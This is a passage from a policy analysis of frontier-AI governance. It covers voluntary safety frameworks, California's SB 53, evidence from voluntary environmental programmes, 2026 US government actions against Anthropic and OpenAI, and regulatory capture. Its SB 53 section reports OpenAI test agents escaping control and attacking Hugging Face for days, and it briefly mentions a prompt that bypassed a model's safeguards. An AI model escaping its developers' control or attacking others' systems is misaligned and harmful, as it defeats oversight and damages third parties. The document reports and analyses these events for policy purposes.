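A company can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first, as several did when they rewrote their frameworks. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to just under half. In both figures, a promise to stop training counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

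Some of the weakened commitments also became harder to check. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The revised version compares the pace only with "historical rates". Anyone trying to show that a model had crossed this threshold would now have to argue about what "substantially" means.

### Promises without a mechanism

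The White House and Seoul commitments had no inspector, which is typical of soft-law programmes on AI. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, another researcher on AI governance, built a database of 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019. Only about three in ten publicly described any mechanism for enforcing or carrying out the programme. Some of these mechanisms were mild, such as an internal committee, so even fewer programmes had an outsider who could check compliance.

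Marchant favours soft law for AI, so this finding comes from a supporter. But it concerns what the programmes contained, and the database can't show how often companies obeyed programmes with a mechanism or ignored those without one. Industries where researchers can measure conduct directly provide evidence on compliance.

### What happened in the chemical industry?

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of codes covering areas such as plant safety and pollution. Members had to take part, but in its first decade the programme had no explicit penalties for those that did little.

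Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who study business and the environment, tested the programme in a 2000 paper. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry, and tracked how the difference changed over time.

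Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, reported that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants owned by non-members.

King and Lenox argue that a programme without sanctions attracts firms that want the reputation of membership without the expense. If the public can't tell diligent members from lazy ones, their reputations benefit equally, but the lazy ones spend less. AI companies have a similar incentive when a government announces a list of signatories and nobody checks whether they comply.

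The comparison with AI has limits. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and journalists follow them closely, so a signatory that neglects its commitments is more likely to be noticed. But regulators could measure a factory's releases in pounds, and no comparable figure exists for how carefully a company tested a model.

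### Who chooses to join?

Studies of voluntary programmes all have to deal with selection bias, because firms that join may differ from those that don't. Suppose some AI companies already test every model and sign a pledge to do so, while others test half of their models and don't sign. The signatories would test twice as large a share of their models as the others, even though the pledge changed nothing.

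Something like this may have happened with the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Dirty firms joined Responsible Care, so comparing members' pollution with everyone else's in a single year would have made the programme look responsible for plants that were dirty before it began. King and Lenox reduced this problem by comparing rates of improvement, but they could not entirely rule out that members' plants were harder to clean up.

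Choosing the wrong starting date causes a related error. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The companies reached the 50% goal a year early. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so some of the reduction came before the programme existed.

In a 2008 review, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides statistically combined earlier studies that compared participants in American voluntary environmental programmes with non-participants. On average the non-participants improved more, by about 8%. Participants did particularly badly in programmes that let them monitor themselves.

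Outside audits may help companies keep voluntary commitments. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, at a few thousand American plants. After adjusting for the kinds of plants that joined, they found that certified plants complied better with clean-air law and cut toxic releases faster than others. The auditors check a plant's management system and set no limit on its pollution, so their task resembles that of the September accord's auditors. These findings are mildly encouraging for the accord if its auditors are as independent as those who certify plants.

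### California's first year of binding duties

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and outsiders can see only part of what the companies have done in response.

| Duty under SB 53 | What outsiders could see by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The frameworks themselves |
| Follow the framework | Little, apart from what companies disclose about each model |
| Publish and justify material changes | Revised frameworks, with explanations of uneven quality |
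| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No official count; the first anonymised yearly summary is due in 2027 |
| Send the state assessments of risk from internal use | Nothing, because these filings are exempt from public records requests |

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how many of the risk assessments arrived on time or whether they were any good.

The published frameworks are only partly due to the law. In the statute's findings, quoted in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

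The law seems to have changed some paperwork. Anthropic produced a separate compliance framework, with four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, the company promises to justify changes within thirty days, and the wording of that promise closely follows the statute. Zhu reports that the company has since withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can see a list of changes but can't check it.

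Zhu found no public explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. That is hard to reconcile with SB 53's duty to publish a justification for material modifications, although the law does not define the term and Zhu had to use a separate definition.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after the law took effect. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. The sample is tiny, and language models did much of the coding, with only one person checking them. The law also requires companies to explain why a framework changed but not to list every change, so a company could comply fully and still leave some changes unclear.

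### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for such a model and that the company had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

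OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability, though it also said that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained its reading in the model's safety report. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

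Before 2026, this dispute would have been only about whether the company had kept its word. SB 53 made it a possible breach of the law, but the wording of the company's own framework gave it a defence. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had noted that it was still legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. A company might respond to this legal risk by writing a clearer framework or one that promises less.

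### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A more serious case showed a gap in the law's coverage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

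The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into another company's computers for days without triggering the duty to report.

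To get the information, the California attorney general had to open a formal investigation in August and serve OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November. In its complaint, it accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state described OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

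The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. A central claim is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. The claim is an example of the indirect enforcement that Marchant described. Such enforcement may discourage false promises, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies against making promises at all.

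No fine under SB 53 itself appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. That November, Ziosi and co-authors said California still needed to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. The year's evidence fits that advice, since the state learned the most by using powers it already had.

### Separating the effect of law from that of publicity

A company may publish a framework and follow it because it fears a fine, bad headlines or both. To tell which matters, researchers need a case where the risk of one changes while the risk of the other stays the same.

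In the late 1990s, federal law began to require water suppliers to report on their drinking water quality every year. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones could publicise it less directly. The limits on contaminants were the same for both. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that the Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail their reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, although the penalties for bad water had not changed.

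Publicity can evidently have a large effect, but AI frameworks are harder for the public to judge than the water reports were. Water customers received standardized information about whether their supplier had broken a fixed limit. Someone who reads two companies' AI frameworks can't easily tell which company runs the greater risk, let alone whether either has kept its commitments.

Journalists never see SB 53's confidential filings, so if companies file detailed assessments on time, fear of bad publicity is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers could see whether they do if state officials published the number of complete, on-time filings, which would not reveal any secrets. The September accord is the opposite case, a public promise with no penalty of its own. From January, outsiders can check whether each company has announced an auditor.

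A better test would need a record of what companies did before they promised anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, and say whether this differs from what they would have done anyway. Companies might exaggerate in such reports, but dated test records and security budgets would be harder to distort.

Yearly audits in Illinois will offer another test from 2028. Developers will already have been publishing frameworks under California's law for two years, so the main change will be the audits themselves. If the first auditors find many breaches that watchdogs and journalists had missed, public pressure was probably failing because outsiders knew too little. If they find few, either the companies were keeping their word or the frameworks promised so little that they were easy to keep.

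Congress might also create a test by accident if it overrode the state laws without replacing their duties. Companies could then choose whether to keep publishing their frameworks in the same detail. Public attention would probably stay much the same, so a sharp drop in disclosure would be good evidence that the legal duty had mattered.

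## Do companies trust the process, and can they refuse?

Fines and bad publicity can push a company to publish a framework, but a reviewer also needs information that a company can easily withhold. The developer holds the model, the test results and the records of what went wrong. Suppose an engineer at Alder, the imagined developer, finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of an unreleased model. Alder could tell CAISI that afternoon, or it could patch the flaw and say nothing, in which case CAISI might never find out.

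Alder is more likely to speak up if it trusts the testers to judge correctly how serious the prompt is and to keep it secret. It also needs to believe that officials won't punish it for being candid. American aviation has offered similar protection since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

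Part of the appeal is that NASA doesn't regulate pilots. CAISI isn't a regulator either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports. In June 2026 the department used that power against a company whose safeguards the government had just helped test.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how a regulator can win cooperation without being naive. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, turn to penalties if a company won't cooperate, and go back to persuasion once it does. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and, above it, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. Persuasion should be enough in most cases because companies know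 that penalties can follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite assumed that companies have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes every company immediately will antagonise those that wanted to comply, but others can easily exploit a regulator that only persuades. The threat of punishment works best when the regulator and the company expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that hiding a flaw saves Alder $3 million, but that if CAISI finds out, Alder will face $1 million of extra checks at every later model review. If CAISI is certain to find out, hiding the flaw saves money only if Alder expects fewer than three more reviews. If the chance of discovery is one in two, hiding it saves money on average only if Alder expects fewer than six.

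The theory also requires the regulator to make clear to companies what counts as cooperation and to have moderate penalties available. A regulator with only a drastic penalty may be too timid to use it, or may use it for something minor.

### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included foreign customers inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one particular company needs a licence for a particular activity. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

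Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters obtained the letter, and according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick gave the risk of access by these services as the reason.

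Neither power clearly covered the directive. The department had previously controlled model weights, but never a model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rules cover particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from any country. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

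The two sides described the danger very differently. Public reporting suggests that an American company had warned officials of a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

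The department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

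### The request to OpenAI

By 5 June, OpenAI had said it would comply with Executive Order 14409 (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). It spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 for officials. Then the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked it to release the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

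The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected limits this severe. In public, the company said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to approve customers one by one.

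| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, already released | GPT-5.6, not yet released |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export control law | None that either side cited; a request |
| Terms | A licence for access by any foreign person | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Practical effect | Both models offline for everyone | A delayed public launch |
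| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| End | 30 June, with access returning from 1 July | Public release on 9 July |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

### Did the government respond as the theory recommends?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and turned to export controls only when it refused. If so, the case fits the pyramid fairly well, because the government tried persuasion, punished a refusal and relented after the company improved its safeguards. However, Anthropic did not mention an earlier request in its own statement.

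Even on Smith's account, the government jumped from the bottom of the pyramid almost to the top. Smith thought Washington was right to act on a real danger but said it had only one regulatory tool. With more tools, officials could have given Anthropic ten days to fix the flaw and fined it if it missed the deadline. They could also have required closer monitoring while hundreds of millions of people kept their access.

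It's also hard to see what Anthropic could have done to avoid the penalty, short of withdrawing its model. In the weeks before the launch, the US and British governments and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had said openly that someone would probably break them eventually. Under responsive regulation, a company that cooperates and admits its weaknesses should get some credit. If a single reported trick can take a model offline, a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say less about its own model's weaknesses.

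OpenAI promised to take part in reviews a week before Anthropic got its letter, so fear of a severe penalty like Anthropic's can't explain that promise. That fear may help explain why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it had not expected. OpenAI gave another reason, that this "short-term step" was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and the release followed 13 days later.

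Cooperating still did a company less harm than refusing. Anthropic lost models that customers were already using, while OpenAI lost time on a launch. But after showing officials its model for a month, OpenAI might have hoped to release it to more than 20 customers.

### What does a refusal cost?

OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). This is legally accurate, since nobody cited a law requiring it to agree. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that it means much in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, includes Ji's argument that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

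One way to judge how voluntary a request is would be to ask whether a company can tell beforehand what the consequences of refusing will be. Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported that Meta turned down the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It could tell beforehand that if it refused, it would have to show in some other way that it complied with the Act.

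An American developer has no such statute, so the consequences of refusing depend on how worried officials are and which of their other powers they use. In February 2026, for instance, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that this led some people to speculate that the June order was aimed at Anthropic. Even if the speculation is wrong, a company that suspects officials of holding a grudge will be careful about what it shows them.

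Anthropic might have beaten the directive in court because it stretched the law so far. But the controls lasted 18 days and a contested case can easily take longer, so a victory could have come too late to be of much use. Even a company with a good legal argument has a strong incentive to settle.

Refusing the September accord seems to have been much easier. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed to it, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft had already agreed to share early versions of its models with CAISI, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported, so it was not avoiding government testing in general. It may have disliked the text, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg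 had drafted, or seen little benefit in a second set of promises.

Neither company has suffered any obvious punishment. That fits the accord's purpose, which Trump described on the day as getting companies to "self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). A company can apparently decline to make a general promise with little consequence, but it can't count on that freedom when officials are worried about one of its models.

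### What do the companies want instead?

OpenAI cooperated in June but said, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that government approval of this kind should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The company wants Congress to set one national standard that replaces the states' laws. 高 describes how Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, plans to get there. States such as California, New York and Illinois would first pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt what they had in common.

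Anthropic wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation. In its statement protesting against the June directive, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It opposes overriding the states' AI safety laws with a federal law unless that law is at least as strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to act, but they disagree about what should happen to state laws if Congress passes a weak one.

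Google prefers a body between government and industry. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, has proposed an independent organisation, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, that would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Legislators would separately update existing laws on matters such as child safety and copyright. Such a body could build expertise that agencies lack, but how much the public should trust it would depend on who paid for it and whether it could publish unfavourable audit results.

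Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned together for open-weight models and against restricting models too early. They argue that open models increase competition and help defenders find flaws. They also have commercial reasons. SmarterX, a commentary site, points out that Microsoft's cloud service earns more when companies use more AI, whether the models are open or closed. The August framework left open-weight models out, so on this point the voluntary process already gives the three companies much of what they asked for.

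Microsoft supports open models, but Smith also agrees that someone should assess frontier models before release, and he complained to Nolan about "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Each of these positions suits the company that holds it. But OpenAI, which cooperated, Anthropic, which lost its models, and Microsoft, which was not a target, all wanted a more settled process than the one they saw in June.

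### Secret models and secret terms

Supporters of informal review can point out that companies have given CAISI unreleased models under it, and that OpenAI let officials examine GPT-5.6 for a month. In a private conversation, an engineer can admit to a half-understood problem that a lawyer would cut from a formal filing. Officials can also discuss classified threats that they could not describe in the Federal Register.

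Most of this requires keeping the model and the tests secret, but not the terms of the review. Drug companies give the FDA trade secrets under published procedures, and a federal employee who leaks them without authorisation commits a crime. A rule or statute can protect confidentiality more firmly than Executive Order 14409, which a developer can't sue to enforce. There is a case for hiding the exact cyber threshold, but it's harder to see why the responsible official's name or a company's right to an explanation should be secret.

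In August, 高 reported that three senior officials jointly led the White House's dealings with AI companies, with no single department or official in charge. A developer that found a serious flaw might reasonably have wondered which official to call, and whether that official's assurances would bind the other two.

The June directive complicates the argument against informality, because it was a legally binding order. Anthropic had to obey it, whereas it could have declined a voluntary review. The directive was hard to trust because officials applied a power with no published standard to one company. A statute that let an official ban any model without giving reasons would have the same fault. But an agreement could be quite predictable if it named the tests, set a deadline for the government's answer and gave companies a way to appeal.

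Officials later made some attempt to settle the terms. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early July they were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad. Those talks helped the companies that took part. Mayer Brown suggest that the Commerce Department could go further and publish a temporary export classification for models above certain technical thresholds. Every developer would then know what worried the government.

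Published thresholds would also treat competitors alike. Anthropic claimed that a rival's model could find the same flaws as Fable, yet only Anthropic had to take its models down. If that claim is true, customers could have switched to the rival and been no safer, while Anthropic lost their business. A rule that covered every model with the same ability would have avoided this. It would also have caused far more disruption, so officials might have thought harder about whether the danger justified it.

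Foreign customers also need predictability. After the shutdown, a British member of parliament said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the shutdown a lesson about relying on too few suppliers. Smith told Nolan that people abroad will not buy American services unless they are confident the supply will continue.

Fixed rules are a weakness in an emergency because a fair procedure takes time. Aviation law partly solves this by letting the Federal Aviation Administration suspend an airline's certificate immediately if it believes there is an emergency. The airline can then ask a separate board to review whether the emergency was real, and the board must decide within five days. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would still have lost its models on 12 June, but it could have had an independent decision within a week.

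It is difficult to measure how much companies still trust the informal process. A company that is afraid to refuse will take part whether or not it trusts the government, so Anthropic's signing of the accord in September, three months after the directive, may not mean that relations had recovered. A better sign would be how early companies volunteer bad news. In October the task force was warning them against "delayed notification", so officials evidently were not confident that companies would report promptly.

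## Which process is easier for industry to capture?

Companies report problems sooner to an agency they trust, but they may trust an agency because it gives them what they want. A private meeting where an engineer admits a flaw also gives the company a chance to argue for an easier test. A few well-connected firms can probably capture an agreement faster than a rule, and with less risk that anyone notices. But formal rulemaking favors companies that can pay for years of drafting, commenting and suing.

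### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and that it mostly serves them. A licence requirement, for instance, keeps competitors out. Stigler pointed out that the federal airline board had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938. A favourable rule can be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars, so only the firms organise. They then give politicians votes and money in return.

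Stigler's theory suggests that leading AI developers would ask for licences that start-ups can't get. Much of the worry about AI, however, is that companies will weaken or prevent regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this "corrosive" capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014).

Carpenter and Moss also thought that scholars alleged capture too readily. A rule that helps an industry may help the public too, and officials can make bad decisions without anyone's influence. Carpenter and Moss wanted proof of capture to include a defensible account of the public interest and evidence that policy had moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. The evidence also had to show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

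Suppose Alder, the imagined developer, lobbies for a shorter review, and officials then shorten it because their testers always finish in two weeks. Alder intended this outcome and got it, but its lobbying may have had no effect, and the public lost nothing.

### Lobbying, expertise, jobs and costs

Lobbying is the most familiar route to capture, and campaign money makes it more persuasive. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

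Officials also depend on companies for knowledge. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes an EPA official who worked closely with industry to avoid writing ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". AI testers have a similar problem. A company can exploit this dependence without lying, by choosing which facts to offer.

People who move between government and industry bring useful experience, but they also bring friendships and may be thinking about their next job. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto adviser in late March 2026. Less than two months later, he spoke by phone with the president about an AI order.

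Finally, a large company may accept an expensive rule because smaller competitors can't afford it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls this a compliance moat. A $2 million annual audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but 10% for one earning $20 million. The three state laws mostly avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on large developers.

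In 2024 Kevin Wei and co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how they thought industry influenced policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape what officials discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about regulation that was weak, missing or too focused on some goals. The interviews took place before the Trump administration's agreements, and they show what experts believed, which is weaker evidence than what companies did. Mehta's newer list overlaps with theirs but adds the hiring of former regulators and a danger the experts did not emphasise, that officials use their power to coerce companies.

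### How legal procedure can produce capture

Formal procedure lets everyone comment and lets judges check the result, which is meant to prevent capture. According to the legal capture argument, these safeguards favour whoever has the most lawyers, even if every official is honest.

An agency wants its rule to survive in court, so its staff write with likely plaintiffs in mind. A company that faces large costs is a likely plaintiff and can afford to prepare its case years in advance. It can fill the record with studies and objections, each of which the agency may have to answer. This gives the agency a reason to settle some of the objections before anyone sues.

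The "logical outgrowth" requirement, which limits later changes to a proposal, makes this worse because it pushes an agency to get the text nearly right before publishing it. At that stage the agency needs technical facts, which companies have, and many public interest groups may not know that staff are writing a rule. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included a complete draft regulation, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun. The official thought the document had a "tremendous impact".

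After publication, the agency takes less legal risk by deleting a requirement than by adding one, because an addition is more likely to surprise people who had no chance to comment on it. The agency can therefore more easily grant a company's request to remove three tests than a campaigner's request to add three.

A company can profit from challenging a rule in court even if it loses, because the lawsuit can delay the rule. Wagner and colleagues cite an estimate that court cases delayed workplace safety standards by an average of two years. Suppose an AI testing rule would cost Alder $50 million at the start. If Alder can earn 8% a year on that money, a two-year delay is worth about $8 million, which would cover a lot of legal fees.

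But campaigners can use the courts too. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules that Wagner and colleagues studied under court-ordered deadlines. Those deadlines followed lawsuits that environmental groups probably brought. If no one had sued, companies might have gone longer without rules. The groups prompted the rules but took much less part in writing them.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Between 1994 and 2009, the EPA issued the 90 rules, which limited toxic emissions from industries such as boat building and coke ovens. Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting bribes and cosy friendships, so if industry still dominated, the procedure itself was the more likely cause. Law students went through the agency's files and counted its contacts with outside groups.

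| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 | 120 to 1 |
| Formal comments after the proposal | 35 | 2.4 | 15 to 1 |

Informal contacts include meetings, calls and letters, but not another 86 written communications per rule that arose from the EPA's formal requests for information. Even without those, about 70% of industry's contacts up to the final rule came before the public saw the proposal. The informal stage was also eight times as lopsided as the formal one.

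These figures count contacts and do not measure influence. Wagner and colleagues had no earlier draft to compare with the proposal, so they could not tell what the meetings had changed. The EPA was also not required to log early contacts, although former employees suggested that the logs it kept did not favour either side.

Changes made after publication were measurable. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues about each rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

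The finding that industry dominated the contacts is much firmer than the finding about how much it gained. An agency that expects pressure might propose a stricter rule than it wants and then weaken it. The students also often disagreed about how to classify the changes, especially the few that favoured the public interest side, and could not reliably separate large changes from small ones.

Other research supports at least part of the finding about influence. In a 2006 study, Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on several dozen low-profile rules from four agencies. Wagner and colleagues report that business sent 57% of these comments and public interest groups 6%. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. The study tested only formal comments, so any influence from earlier meetings would be additional.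 In an older and more reassuring study of eight rules, Marissa Golden found that agencies rarely made major changes, and that the changes they made tended to favour supporters of the original proposal.

The White House's review of rules gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules and found that change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but did not find this when only public interest groups did. In an earlier count by the Center for Progressive Reform, industry made up 65% of participants in these lobbying meetings and public interest groups 12% (*New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*). The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but its count fits the pattern found elsewhere.

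Pressure can continue after a rule is final. The EPA revised about 70% of the 90 rules, on average five times each, and most of those revisions skipped notice and comment. Courts reviewed only 8% of the rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

A compulsory review of frontier models would get far more attention. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air rules, and those 12 drew about ten public interest comments each, compared with about one for each of the others. An AI rule would probably attract many campaigners at first, but they might have more trouble keeping up when the discussion turned to details such as how many attempts a model gets at each hacking test.

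The air rules also suggest that agreements are vulnerable to capture. These rulemakings were most unbalanced during the private discussion before publication, and an agreement with the White House can be negotiated entirely in private.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent more than three years on rules for software that makes or influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. It published a formal proposal in November 2024, and its board adopted a much narrower version in July 2025. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains each change.

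| In the 2024 proposal | In the final rules | Agency's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Only software that replaces the human decision, or substantially does | Focus on riskier uses; match other jurisdictions; simplify compliance |
| Decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, among others | Those three dropped; lending, housing, education, jobs and health care kept | Simplify compliance |
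| Profiling people for behavioural advertising | Dropped | Simplify compliance |

The proposal could have covered a landlord who uses software to score possible tenants, even if a person made the final choice. Under the final rules, the duties on automated decisions don't apply to the landlord if that person understands the score, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the software. The agency also dropped a plan to collect shortened versions of companies' risk assessments. Companies will instead report how many assessments they did and swear that they did them, and the agency can ask for the full reports.

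Business had requested much of this. In February 2025 the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), asked the agency to cover only significant decisions "made without human involvement" and to remove the advertising provisions. It argued that the draft went beyond the agency's legal powers. Legislators and Governor Newsom made similar complaints, Newsom in a letter that KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* called unusual. About a week before his letter, nearly 30 unions and digital rights and privacy groups had written to ask the agency to hold firm.

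Staff estimated that the changes cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempted 90% of the businesses originally covered, as reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track* (2025). Business had sent about 90% of the comments on earlier drafts. Two leaders whom observers considered pro-consumer had recently left the agency.

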